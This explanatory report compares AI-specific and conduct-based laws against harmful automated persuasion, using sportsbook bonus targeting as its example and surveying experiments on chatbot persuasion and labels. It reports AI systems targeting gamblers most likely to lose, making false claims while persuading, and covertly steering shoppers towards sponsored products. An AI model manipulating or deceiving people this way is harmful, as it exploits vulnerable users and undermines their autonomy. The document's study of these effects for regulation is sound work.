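# Technology-Specific and Conduct-Based Rules for Harmful Automated Persuasion

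## What is the difference between a rule about AI and a rule about conduct?

Automated persuasion uses software to try to change what people believe or do. The software chooses or writes the message, picks the recipient or sets the timing. Casinos, lenders, insurers, political campaigns and telephone marketers all use it, and much of it is harmless. Lawmakers have two basic kinds of rule for the harmful part. A technology-specific rule applies only to people who use a named technology, such as AI or an automatic dialler. A conduct-based rule forbids an act, such as deceiving a customer, whatever tool the offender uses.

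New York's gambling regulator proposed a rule close to each kind in October 2026. As Pearson reported in *New York Plans Stronger Sports Betting Regulation to Curb Gambling Addiction* (2026), one rule would bar companies from using AI to customise bonuses or wagers. Another would make sportsbooks (companies that take bets on sport) identify at-risk bettors by set thresholds and check in with them. A sportsbook could avoid the AI rule by going back to older marketing methods, but it would still have to check in with at-risk bettors.

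### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Scholars disagree about where to draw the lines between persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as any influence on belief or action that a person could, at least in theory, resist. This includes rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, and manipulation, which exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. Deception, which plants a false belief, is a type of manipulation. Coercion is not a form of persuasion, because it works through incentives that nobody could be expected to resist, such as a threat of violence.

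Cheong's *Manipulative Technologies, Privacy, and Free Speech Values* describes how the legal scholar Helen Norton classifies influence differently. She limits persuasion to forthright appeals to another person's judgement. Deception involves false claims about checkable facts. Manipulation is hidden influence that exploits emotional or cognitive weaknesses. Coercion is blunt, so its target knows about it.

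The important similarity between the two schemes, for a lawmaker, is that manipulation needs no false statement. An offer such as "Bet $50 tonight and get $25 in bonus credit" can be entirely true and still reach a customer when they are most vulnerable to it. A law against false or misleading statements usually won't cover such an offer.

Whether manipulation has to be hidden is less settled. Rathenau Instituut's *Five conclusions about AI and manipulation*, which sums up a Dutch series of expert interviews, includes two views. The philosopher Michael Klenk locates manipulation in the influencer's carelessness about the other person, while the researcher Tjerk Timan stresses that the target is unaware of something the influencer knows. Someone who receives a bonus offer knows that the sportsbook wants another bet, but cannot see why the offer came that night. If a statute uses the word "manipulation"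 without defining it, a court will have to decide whether an offer is hidden enough to qualify when only the reason for its timing is hidden.

The boundary with honest persuasion is also unclear. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites good medical evidence and also shames the client about their body. They concede that the distinction is important in theory but hard to maintain in practice.

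El-Sayed and colleagues map eight types of harm, and four concerns recur in most of the law on the subject: money, health, votes and autonomy, meaning a person's capacity to make their own decisions. Autonomy differs from the other three. Lost savings or a bad night's sleep are outcomes of persuasion, whereas many philosophers hold that the process of manipulation wrongs a person even when things turn out well. For example, a gambler who gives in to a manipulative offer and wins has lost no money, and so has no complaint under a law that requires a financial loss.

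### The parts of a rule

Any rule against harmful persuasion has to specify whom it binds, what triggers it, what act it forbids, what state of mind someone must prove, and what result, if any, must follow. The advertising provisions in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Gaming* (2026) illustrate these parts well because they are short and differ from one another.

These rules bind gambling licensees, and they cover advertising "by or on behalf of" a licensee, so a licensee can't avoid them by hiring an outside marketing firm. Other drafters set the scope differently. New York's proposed AI rule would bind every gambling licensee in the state, not only sportsbooks, according to Tupikova (2026), in *New York Proposes Banning AI-Tailored Gambling Offers*.

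The trigger may be a technology, a product or a channel. A rule about AI has a technology trigger, and a rule about "microbets" (wagers on a single event within a game) has a product trigger. Connecticut's ban on targeting people who have excluded themselves from gambling lists channels such as email, telephone calls and text messages, but the list follows the words "including, but not limited to", so the ban would also cover new channels.

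That provision forbids directing gambling promotions at specific excluded individuals. It has no mental element, so a licensee can violate it without intending to. The same act also forbids language "designed to appeal specifically" to people under 21, which makes purpose matter. It also forbids misleading information that "would reasonably be expected" to mislead patrons, a test that depends mostly on what a sensible person would foresee rather than what the advertiser thought.

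The last part is the result element, the effect that must occur before anyone has broken the rule. Connecticut's advertising provisions have no result element, so a prohibited advertisement is a violation even if every reader deletes it. A business breaks a rule against "causing loss" only when a customer loses money.

Technology-specific and conduct-based rules are two ends of a range. "No sportsbook may use AI" would be at one end and "no one may exploit another person's weakness" at the other. Most real texts fall between them because they name a tool and also say what people may not do with it. The EU's ban on manipulative AI combines a technology, a type of technique and a serious harm. DLA Piper's *EU AI Act for the gambling sector* applies the ban to software that adjusts bonus triggers when a player shows markers of harm.

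### One offer, four drafts

Suppose a customer of a sportsbook has had a bad evening. The sportsbook sends a bonus offer at the moment when the customer is likeliest to bet again. There are three ways it might have picked the customer and the moment:

- (a) An employee looks down a spreadsheet of the day's losses and picks names.
- (b) A fixed rule sends the offer to anyone who has just lost $200.
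- (c) A trained model, which has learned from past customers' records who responds to what, selects the customer and the time.

The example closely resembles a reported case. Defector's *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery* (2026) describes a *New York Times* investigation of the betting company DraftKings, in which a former data analyst, Jayden Butts, described testing a model on real casino customers. Each week, the model used a customer's recent activity to calculate a score called "elasticity". Customers with below-average scores got fewer incentives. Butts said the model could identify the people most likely to be swayed by promotions and, among them, those most likely to lose. DraftKings replied that such tools are no different from other companies' marketing tools.

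The fixed rule is also a realistic example. Jake Shannin, who worked on a separate DraftKings project to predict problem gambling, told the *Times* that "even with simple rules" one could do better than guessing at who would need an intervention. If so, a company could presumably use simple rules to target promotions at some of the same people.

The recipient usually cannot tell the methods apart. In Pearson and Alcantara (2026), *I Deliberately Bet Like a Problem Gambler. DraftKings Made Me a VIP*, Pearson lost $1,800 on basketball in one night and received an email about DraftKings' VIP programme the next day. Such an email reads the same whether a clerk, a threshold rule or a neural network prompted it.

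Now take four one-sentence drafts.

- AI draft: "No sportsbook may use artificial intelligence to choose which customer receives an offer, or when."
- Message draft: "No sportsbook may send a customer a promotional message."
- Warning-signs draft: "No sportsbook may exploit signs of problem gambling to induce a bet."
- Manipulation draft: "No one may cause another person financial loss by manipulation."

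| Draft | Catches | Misses | Harmless cases it also catches | What someone must prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | (c); (b) only if the definition of AI is broad | (a), and usually (b) | A model that picks the date of a cautious customer's birthday bonus | That software within the definition chose the customer or the moment |
| Message | (a), (b) and (c) | The same bonus on a banner inside the app | A newsletter to every customer | That the sportsbook sent a promotional message |
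| Warning-signs | (a), (b) and (c), if the loss counts as a sign | Offers that follow losses too ordinary to count as a sign | Few, if the list of signs is good | That the customer showed a sign and the sportsbook exploited it |
| Manipulation | (a), (b) and (c) in principle, in any trade | Offers that the customer ignores, or bets that the customer wins | Few, if the word has a clear meaning | Manipulation, a loss, and that one caused the other |

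The AI draft resembles several real bills. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the racing, pari-mutuel wagering and breeding law* (2025), for example, would bar mobile sportsbooks from using AI to track betting habits and create individual promotions based on them. The AI draft is under-inclusive, meaning it misses cases that cause the same harm, because the customer in (a) is as tempted as the customer in (c). It is also open to evasion, which means changing the form of a practice to escape the rule while the harm continues. A sportsbook could train a model once, learn from it that customers tend to come back after losing about $200, then switch the model off and write that number into a fixed rule. This would turn method (c) into method (b) while keeping most of its effect.

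A ban on a technology can also prohibit harmless uses. The Illinois General Assembly's *An Act concerning gaming* (2025), a bill, would forbid sportsbooks from using AI to track an individual's bets for any purpose. On its face, that would stop a sportsbook from using a model to identify a customer in trouble. A committee version of the Connecticut General Assembly's gaming act had the same ban with an exception for identifying potential problem gamblers, though the enacted text does not include the ban. The exception is sensible, but it leaves the sportsbook with the same analysis it would need for targeting, so an inspector has to find out how the company used it.

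The message draft mentions neither AI nor harm, and it is by far the easiest to enforce, since the messages in the customer's inbox are the evidence. But it is broad enough to forbid the newsletter along with the midnight bonus, and it still misses a bonus that pops up when the customer opens the app. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, prefers a different broad rule. *DraftKings Is Using AI to Supercharge the Harms of Online Behavioral Advertising* (Nishar, 2026) restates the group's position that lawmakers should ban all advertising that companies personalise with data about a person's behaviour, whether or not they use AI. That ban would cover all three methods and still allow the newsletter.

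Under the warning-signs draft, the argument is about what counts as a warning sign instead of what counts as AI. Legal Sports Report's *New York Sports Betting Regulator Proposes Using Biometrics For All Bets* lists eleven signs from an earlier version of New York's proposal, including depositing more than $10,000 in 24 hours, cancelling a withdrawal three times in ten days, and finishing two sessions in a week with less than $1 in the account. A single $200 loss is not on the list. If a statute adopted that list as its definition, the fixed rule in (b) would be lawful whenever the customer showed none of the listed signs.

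The word "exploit" causes a subtler problem. If it implies knowledge, the rule is easiest to apply to the employee in (a), who looked at the losses and chose. The model in (c) may contain no variable called "problem gambling". It may just predict that people who make repeated late-night deposits will respond well to bonuses, and perhaps nobody at the company ever looked. So a rule that applies in the same words to every tool can still restrict automated methods less because of the state of mind it requires. Drafters can reduce this problem by covering what the sportsbook should have known. Internal warnings would also help show what the company knew. Two former DraftKings employees told the *Times* that they had raised concerns about exploiting problem gamblers and that the company had told them not to put protections in place.

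The manipulation draft covers the most conduct but also requires the most proof, and causation is the hardest part to prove. In a made-up example, 30 of every 100 losing customers would bet again that night without an offer, and 45 would with one. If the offer deters nobody, it accounts for 15 of the 45 bets. The chance that it made the difference for any single customer who sues is therefore about one in three, which falls short of the "more likely than not" standard in ordinary US civil cases. In general, if a share *p* bets without the offer and a share *q* bets with it, the chance is (*q* − *p*)/*q*, which exceeds one half only when the offer more than doubles the betting rate. A regulator who can sue over the whole group is better placed, because 15 extra bets per 100 customers is a solid finding even if nobody can identify which 15.

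A violation may be easier to prove here for the trained model than for the other two methods. To learn whose behavior its bonuses change, a company has to estimate something very like *q* − *p*, and its test results would be good evidence for anyone able to obtain them. The employee with the spreadsheet leaves no such record. Outsiders are still at a disadvantage. Rathenau Instituut notes that the effects of manipulation are hard to demonstrate, partly because manipulation is not transparent, and that even potential damage is hard to prove.

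### Why "AI" is hard to define

The AI draft avoids all these problems with signs, knowledge and causation, provided that it is clear what counts as AI. The New York Assembly and Illinois bills do not define the term. Connecticut's committee version borrowed a definition from section 51-10e of the state's statutes, which is in the title on courts.

Two definitions already in force show how much a rule's coverage depends on its wording. The EU's AI Act covers a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Its recitals, the explanatory text that precedes the articles, exclude systems that run on rules "defined solely by natural persons". The definition therefore excludes the $200 rule in (b) if a manager chose the number. If a model produced the number, the answer is less clear. The European Commission's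 2025 guidelines on the definition also exclude some uses of linear and logistic regression, which are decades-old statistical methods. A single logistic regression could work well enough as model (c).

The United States Congress wrote a wider definition into section 238 of its defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. Under that definition, AI "includes" five kinds of thing, among them a set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task". Deciding which losing customer to tempt is surely a cognitive task when the employee in (a) does it, so a lawyer could argue that the fixed rule in (b) approximates it. The sportsbook's lawyer would answer that a single threshold approximates nothing. Congress wrote the definition to organise research at the Department of Defense, where an imprecise boundary does little harm, but in a prohibition backed by fines, that boundary is what parties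 would litigate.

Part of the difficulty is that the methods form a continuum. Two thresholds, a points system, a regression and a decision tree all fall between a single threshold and a neural network, and no step is obviously the one where AI begins. Companies can also combine methods. If the employee in (a) sorts the spreadsheet by a score from a supplier's model, a person still picks the names, but the score largely determines which ones. Chris Reynolds, whose company Epoxy.ai sells personalisation to sportsbooks, told the gambling news site InGame, "Let's say you ban AI in gambling. What does that even mean?" Reynolds has an obvious interest in the answer, and a ban on one use of AI is easier to apply than the total ban he describes. But nobody can enforce the AI draft against method (b) without first answering his question.

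A drafter can drop the word "AI" and regulate "any automated system that selects the recipient or timing of an offer". That wording clearly covers (b) and (c) and excludes only the employee. It also covers very simple software, including the timer that sends a birthday bonus. A technology trigger this broad excludes little besides work done by hand, so the rule's reach depends almost entirely on how it describes the forbidden act.

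## How persuasive is AI, and do labels reduce its effect?

A rule that names AI is easier to justify if AI changes the size or kind of harm that persuasion does. An AI message might be more persuasive than a human one, and AI messages might also cost less to produce, reach more people, or be tailored to each of them. A well-enforced rule against old tricks may be enough if AI mainly makes them cheaper, but lawmakers have a better reason to single AI out if it can talk people into things that no human could.

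### Persuasive power

*Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, who pooled 121 randomised experiments and found that AI and people had similar effects on attitudes and actual behaviour. But those experiments predate today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

Newer models are most persuasive in conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) asked UK adults to rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with a model that argued for it. A control group had no persuasive conversation. Reading a 200-word message by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 raised agreement by 6.9 points relative to the control group, and chatting with the same model raised it by 3.6 points more than the message did.

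*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested similar conversations around real votes. In the United States, participants exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential race. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the average gain for the model's candidate at 2–3 points out of 100. 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris, about four times the effect of video ads in the 2016 and 2020 elections. Scientific American reports stronger results in Canada and Poland. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, the shift reached double digits, perhaps because fewer voters had firm views.

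Ads are a weak baseline, though. These conversations lasted about six minutes, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, which is far longer than most ads. A fairer test compares AI with people who have the same task and the same amount of time.

For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had each participant debate either another person or GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, for about ten minutes. Without personal information about its opponent, GPT-4 was about as persuasive as a human. When it also had the opponent's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics, the odds that the opponent ended up agreeing more were 81.2% higher than in ordinary debates between people. This means that if one debate of each kind were compared and they weren't equally persuasive, the debate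 with GPT-4 would be the more persuasive one 64.4% of the time (1.812/2.812).

Newer models have since out-persuaded much stronger human opponents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested several, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. AI beat ordinary members of the public by 8.2 points, the top performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9 and elite debaters by 4.6. The debaters, four of them world champions, had chosen the topics, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000.

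Most of AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took 95 seconds to write them, while the models averaged 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and pace, the two groups tied, though by then the debaters had also had eight hours of coaching. The GPT-4 debates fit this pattern, since the researchers had told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. So AI has a clear advantage per conversation, but there is no sign that it has one per word over a well-coached expert. The experiment also disabled copying and pasting, which may have slowed people down more than real work would. A call-centre worker with prepared answers might do better.

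### Donations, petitions and purchases

Most of the relevant law is about what people do with their money, health and votes, which is harder to measure than their opinions. In a further experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people £1 and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a chat. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a chat on a neutral topic. Canvassers from a firm that had fundraised for the charity for years raised it by less than 7 pence.

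In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used AI models to urge people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, with their real names and email addresses. A short chat raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports the experiment closest to commerce. Participants chose an e-book to receive from a catalogue in which the researchers had secretly designated one title in five as sponsored. When a search engine put sponsored titles near the top, 22.4% of people picked one, barely above the 20% expected by chance. When a chatbot listed sponsored titles first, 26.8% did, which was not a statistically significant difference from the search engine. When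 the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored titles, 61.2% did.

The instruction to steer customers therefore mattered far more than the switch from a search box to a chatbot. That favours a rule against steering over a rule against chatbots, at least for shopping. But the experiment had no human salesperson, so it can't show whether AI steers customers better than a person would.

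| Experiment | Participants | Comparison | Effect straight afterwards | Later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, political issues | 76,977 UK adults | No persuasive conversation | 9.4 points in an average condition | 36–42% of the effect left after a month |
| Lin and colleagues, US election | About 2,300 US adults | Models for opposing candidates | 2–3 points | About a third left after a month |
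| Salvi and colleagues, debates | 900 people | Human opponents | 81.2% higher odds of greater agreement, with personal data | Measured only after the debate |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, expert persuaders | 6,923 people, including the donation test | Five groups of human persuaders | 4.1–8.2 points more than humans | 1.5 points more than humans after 5–10 months |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, petitions | 14,779 UK adults | Neutral chat with AI | 12.8 and 19.7 points more signing | Measured only after the chat |
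| Salvi and colleagues, e-books | 2,012 frequent e-book readers | Search engine with sponsored titles near the top | 61.2% against 22.4% chose a sponsored title | Measured only in the same session |

### Cost, scale and personalisation

The pay rates in the expert study give a rough idea of how much money AI saves. Members of the public earned £12 an hour for persuading, and canvassers earned £140, which was presumably well above their normal wage. A typical 14-minute conversation therefore cost £2.80 with a member of the public as the persuader and about £33 with a canvasser. A model can generate its half of that conversation, which is under 2,000 words, for pennies.

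Small models can be persuasive too. Hackenburg and colleagues took a version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a laptop and added a second model that picked the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. Someone who wanted to run a scam or a covert political campaign could do the same without any AI company's permission.

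Chatbot persuasion still takes the listener's time. Participants in the expert study earned about £12 an hour, but a political campaign has to find people who will talk to its chatbot for free. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) concludes that traditional campaigning is still much easier to scale than chatbot persuasion. A sportsbook or an online lender has less trouble finding an audience, because its customers already open its app and read its messages. So the case that AI increases the scale of persuasion is probably stronger for companies with existing customers than for campaigns without a ready audience.

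The evidence that personalisation makes AI more persuasive is weaker than commonly assumed. Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about participants' existing views, and in some versions their demographics and politics too. This added only 0.43 points to an effect of about 8.5 points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports that messages were more persuasive in marketing, politics and health when ChatGPT matched them to people's psychological traits.

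The GPT-4 debates no longer look like strong evidence for personalisation. The original article reported that GPT-4 with personal data significantly outperformed GPT-4 without it. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reported that this result came from a calculation error. The corrected difference in odds is 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the results are consistent with personal data making no difference or a very large one.

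These experiments also tested only personalised wording. None measured the added effect of a model choosing who gets a message and when, as in the sportsbook example, so the small effects of tailored wording should not reassure a gambling regulator much.

### Persuasion and accuracy

The most persuasive models tend to make the most factual claims, and not all of those claims are true. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims that models made in the conversations and rated 81% of them accurate. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence raised its persuasive effect by 27% compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. But with that instruction, only 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. One explanation, offered in Science News, is that anyone who needs enough facts will eventually run out of good ones.

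The false claims seem to be a by-product of the models making so many claims, not the source of their persuasiveness. When the researchers told one model to make information up, its claims became slightly less accurate but it was no more persuasive. In the expert study, unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 for models held to human speed. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

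Listeners are bad at noticing the errors. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. A rule against false statements would therefore apply to many claims, but its enforcer would have to check facts, because victims will rarely complain. Removing every false claim would probably leave a model nearly as persuasive, since true claims work about as well.

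Across the countries and models Lin and colleagues tested, models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones, even though the researchers had told all of them to stick to facts.

### From a paid survey to harm in the world

A ten-point shift on a survey scale does not mean that ten more people in a hundred will vote, buy or bet differently. In the petition study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and found no correlation between how far each changed opinions of a petition and how many signatures it produced. Arguing with facts was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of eight ways to get signatures. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who did.

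Experiments on opinions are hard to use for predicting losses from gambling or fraud. A person with a gambling problem may need only a prompt to bet, without being convinced that betting is a good idea, and these experiments don't measure the effect of such prompts.

Most of the effect on opinions also fades. After five to ten months, AI's effect in the expert study had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. How much this matters depends on the harm. A chat in June will move few votes in a November election if its effect has mostly worn off by then. But a customer who places a bet ten minutes after an offer has lost the money even if the offer no longer appeals the next day. In the donation experiment, the charity kept the original gifts even though AI had no detectable effect on a fresh decision about four and a half months later.

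The stakes in these experiments were also small. Participants gave away part of a £1 bonus, signed a petition or chose a book. None placed a bet or lost savings, and it would be hard to get ethical approval for an experiment in which they did. The e-book study comes closest to measuring regret. At the end, the researchers told participants which titles they had promoted, then let them swap their book for $1. In the groups that the chatbot had tried to persuade, the share who kept the book fell by about 5 percentage points. Some people evidently felt differently about their choice after learning this, but most did not.

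Persuasion is not always harmful. A model that raises money for children or corrects a false belief uses much the same methods as one that sells bad loans. The experiments support the claim that AI can change behaviour more than skilled people can, at least in text and at low stakes. They provide much less evidence about how much financial or physical harm results, which a lawmaker would need to know to write a result element.

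### Do labels reduce the effect?

Disclosure is the most common remedy aimed specifically at AI. Some laws require labels on AI-made political ads, and others require bots to identify themselves. A label could be worth having because people want to know who or what they are dealing with, but it prevents harmful persuasion only if it makes the message less persuasive.

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on whether labels reduce persuasion, with 1,601 Americans. Everyone read an AI-written message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some readers that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert wrote it, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages raised support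 by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. Compared with no label, the AI label is unlikely to have removed more than about two points, or a fifth of the effect, based on the confidence interval.

That is fairly good evidence against relying on labels, but it has limits. The label described the model as an "expert", which may have worked as a recommendation. The messages were short, factual and about policies on which few people had strong views. The experiment took place in July 2024, and people's attitudes to AI may have changed since then.

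Other experiments give mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) surveys several, including one in which people judged arguments with an AI label significantly less persuasive than identical arguments with a human label. The results may differ partly because the experiments measured different things. People can call a message unconvincing and still change their minds after reading it, so Gallegos and colleagues measured support for the policy before and after. The AI in the election experiments also shifted participants' views, even though they knew it would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025).

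A label can also disclose a motive instead of a technology. In one version of the e-book experiment, Salvi and colleagues warned people that the chatbot would promote some titles and put a "Sponsored" label on each one. The share who chose a sponsored title fell from 61.2% to 55.5%. This drop was not statistically significant, but the data are consistent with a real drop of up to roughly 12 points. The label helped people recognise which titles the chatbot had promoted, but many still chose those titles.

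Fewer people chose a sponsored title when the chatbot was told to hide its intentions (40.7%) than with the label, presumably because a chatbot that has to be subtle can't promote titles as forcefully. That is still nearly double the rate with the search engine, and very few people could tell which titles the chatbot had favoured. A company that cares more about avoiding complaints than maximising sales might therefore choose secrecy.

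Doubts about a model's politics seem to reduce its persuasiveness more than knowing that it is a machine. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued against people's economic misconceptions and was less persuasive when they thought it had a partisan bias. Its messages were meant to explain what most academic economists believe, so an effective warning can weaken honest persuasion as well as harmful persuasion.

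AI labels carry the same risk, though the evidence is divided. Gallegos and colleagues corrected the factual errors in their messages, so their experiment tested honest ones, and the AI label reduced neither perceived accuracy nor people's willingness to share them. Older participants were an exception on persuasion, moving about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human label. Gallegos and colleagues also cite Altay and Gilardi, who found that people distrust headlines with an AI label even when the headlines are true or a human wrote them. In another experiment in the 2024 survey, people preferred vaccine messages from human authorities to effective ones with an AI label. A health agency that follows a labelling law could therefore become slightly less persuasive, while a scammer who ignores the law loses nothing unless caught.

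Labeling an ad could also hurt the candidate, because voters might accept the ad's argument and still think less of a campaign that used AI to make it. None of these experiments tested how an AI label on a candidate's own ad affects support for the candidate. The finding that labels barely change the effect of a policy message therefore doesn't show that labels are harmless to the politicians who use them.

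## What does legal theory predict for each kind of rule?

How well each kind of law would restrain a company that uses a persuasive chatbot depends on how companies, regulators and courts respond to the law's wording. The persuasion experiments measure how far a chatbot can influence people, not how these groups would respond to a law. Legal scholars have argued about those responses for decades, mostly in other fields such as copyright, police surveillance and company accounts.

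### When is a precise rule worth writing?

Louis Kaplow, a lawyer and economist, gave the standard analysis in *Rules versus Standards* (1992). A precise rule, such as "do not drive above 55 miles per hour", settles what is illegal before anyone acts. An open standard, such as "do not drive at an excessive speed", leaves a court to settle it afterwards. In both cases, someone has to work out which speeds are excessive. The legislature does this once under the precise rule, whereas under the standard every careful driver has to guess or pay for advice, and courts have to decide case by case.

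Let *D* be the extra cost of writing the precise version of a rule, *s* the saving each time someone applies it, and *n* the number of times it is applied. The precise version is therefore worth writing when *D* < *s* × *n*.

Suppose a gambling regulator could ban "exploiting signs of problem gambling" without listing the signs, or spend an extra $2 million on research and hearings to list them. If the list saves $40,000 per case in expert evidence and lawyers' time, it pays for itself after 50 cases. Over 200 cases it saves $6 million net, but over ten cases it loses $1.6 million.

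Kaplow counts legal advice as well as court cases, and the advice can matter more. If 30 sportsbooks each ask a lawyer about 20 promotions a year, and the list saves $2,000 per consultation, the saving is $1.2 million a year. That would cover the cost of the list in 20 months, even if no case reaches a court.

This assumes that the list stays accurate. If the regulator had to redo it every year, it would spend $2 million to save $1.2 million. Precise rules therefore suit behaviour that is both common and stable. Gamblers have long chased their losses, but the software that predicts who will do so changes constantly, so a precise list of warning signs should last longer than a precise list of AI techniques.

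### What does "technology-neutral" mean?

A technology-neutral rule applies in the same way whatever technology someone uses. People often assume that such a rule must be vague, but Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, show that neutrality and precision are separate choices. A ban on noise above 50 decibels at night is neutral and precise. A town law that tells people with leaf blowers to "exercise courtesy" names a technology and is still vague. The same four combinations are available for sportsbooks:

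| | Precise | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Names a technology | No sportsbook may use a machine-learning model to time an offer | A sportsbook that uses AI must take reasonable care not to tempt people with gambling problems |
| Technology-neutral | No sportsbook may send an offer within 24 hours of a customer losing $200 | No sportsbook may exploit signs of problem gambling |

The 24-hour rule applies whether a sportsbook uses an employee with a spreadsheet, a fixed threshold or a trained model. An inspector could check compliance from two timestamps and an account balance, but a sportsbook could avoid the rule by waiting 25 hours.

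Neutrality is also a matter of degree. Crootof and Ard imagine a park rule that could ban AK-47s, guns, weapons, or any activity that might hurt others. Each successive version covers more and leaves more to interpret.

Reed (2007) pointed out in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* that even people who favour neutrality mean different things by it. For example, Reed distinguishes a rule that is indifferent to technology from a rule that names a technology but is neutral about how anyone builds it. A ban on "any automated system" that times offers is the second kind.

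Lawmakers may also want neutrality for different reasons. *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?* (Koops, 2006) identified four: achieving a particular effect, treating online and offline conduct equivalently, avoiding discrimination between technologies with similar effects, and making the law last. These aims can conflict. For example, a requirement to prove knowledge restricts a model less than an employee, so a lawmaker who wants a rule to affect both equally might have to word it differently for each.

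Koops concluded that legislation should avoid naming technologies only to the extent that it still gives people enough legal certainty. One suggested solution is to legislate on several levels. For example, a statute could ban exploiting signs of problem gambling, while the regulator keeps a list of those signs and reviews it every two years. This provides much of the certainty of a precise rule without requiring the legislature to keep up with the industry.

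### Arguments over neutrality

The usual argument for technology neutrality is that it saves lawmakers from amending the law for every invention. US copyright law, for instance, covers copying by any method "now known or later developed". General wording can also help legislators agree on an aim when they would disagree about particular cases.

Barrington (2025) similarly argues in *Generative AI is Neither Too Unprecedented Nor Too New to Regulate* that the harms of generative AI are old and only their scale and speed are new, so governments should use existing product-liability law and each industry's rules. One of Barrington's examples is the Take It Down Act, a US law against non-consensual intimate images. AI helped prompt it, but the law covers both authentic and AI-generated images.

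But changes in scale can undermine a neutral law too. AI makes persuasive conversations much cheaper, and a law that relies on victims to complain one at a time may have worked partly because persuasion was expensive. Crootof and Ard give other examples of neutral wording that rests on hidden assumptions. A law requiring regular rest stops for trucks assumes the driver needs sleep, and the old doctrine that landowners own the air "up to the heavens" assumed nobody could fly through it.

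Paul Ohm's *The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws* (2010) makes the best-known case for laws that name specific technologies. A law about telephones loses its relevance when people move to the internet, so the legislature has to revisit the issue. The law in effect expires when the technology changes instead of on an arbitrary date. This is most useful when lawmakers know little, because their mistakes lapse with the law.

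Ohm's argument was about police surveillance, and it is weaker for a ban on harmful persuasion. When such a ban lapses, the harmful practice becomes legal again until someone passes a new law. Scattered gamblers and borrowers would have to push for that law against a few companies with lobbyists, so an expiry date favours the companies unless the legislature is unusually attentive.

Congress meant the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 to accommodate new technology, yet parts of it are decades out of date, according to Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026). Congress has not replaced it, even though its age is visible. This history should caution both those who expect flexible laws to last and those who expect Congress to replace laws that are visibly outdated. Cooper (2026), in *Harmonizing ECPA to Close Gaps and Increase Statutory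 Coherence*, argues that surveillance law needs technology-neutral rules, the opposite of Ohm's conclusion.

Greenberg (2016), in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, calls neutrality "suboptimal and often self-defeating", using copyright as the example. Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, sets out the four problems that Greenberg identifies:

- Prediction: legislators can't foresee what it will cost to apply an old law to a new invention.
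- Penumbra: broad wording has a wide zone of doubt at its edges, and people litigate there for years because Congress thinks the law needs no update.
- Perspective: judges disagree about whether to look at how a device works or at what it does. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying, but courts found them liable on different grounds.
- Pretence: applying old rules to new businesses can protect established companies while looking even-handed.

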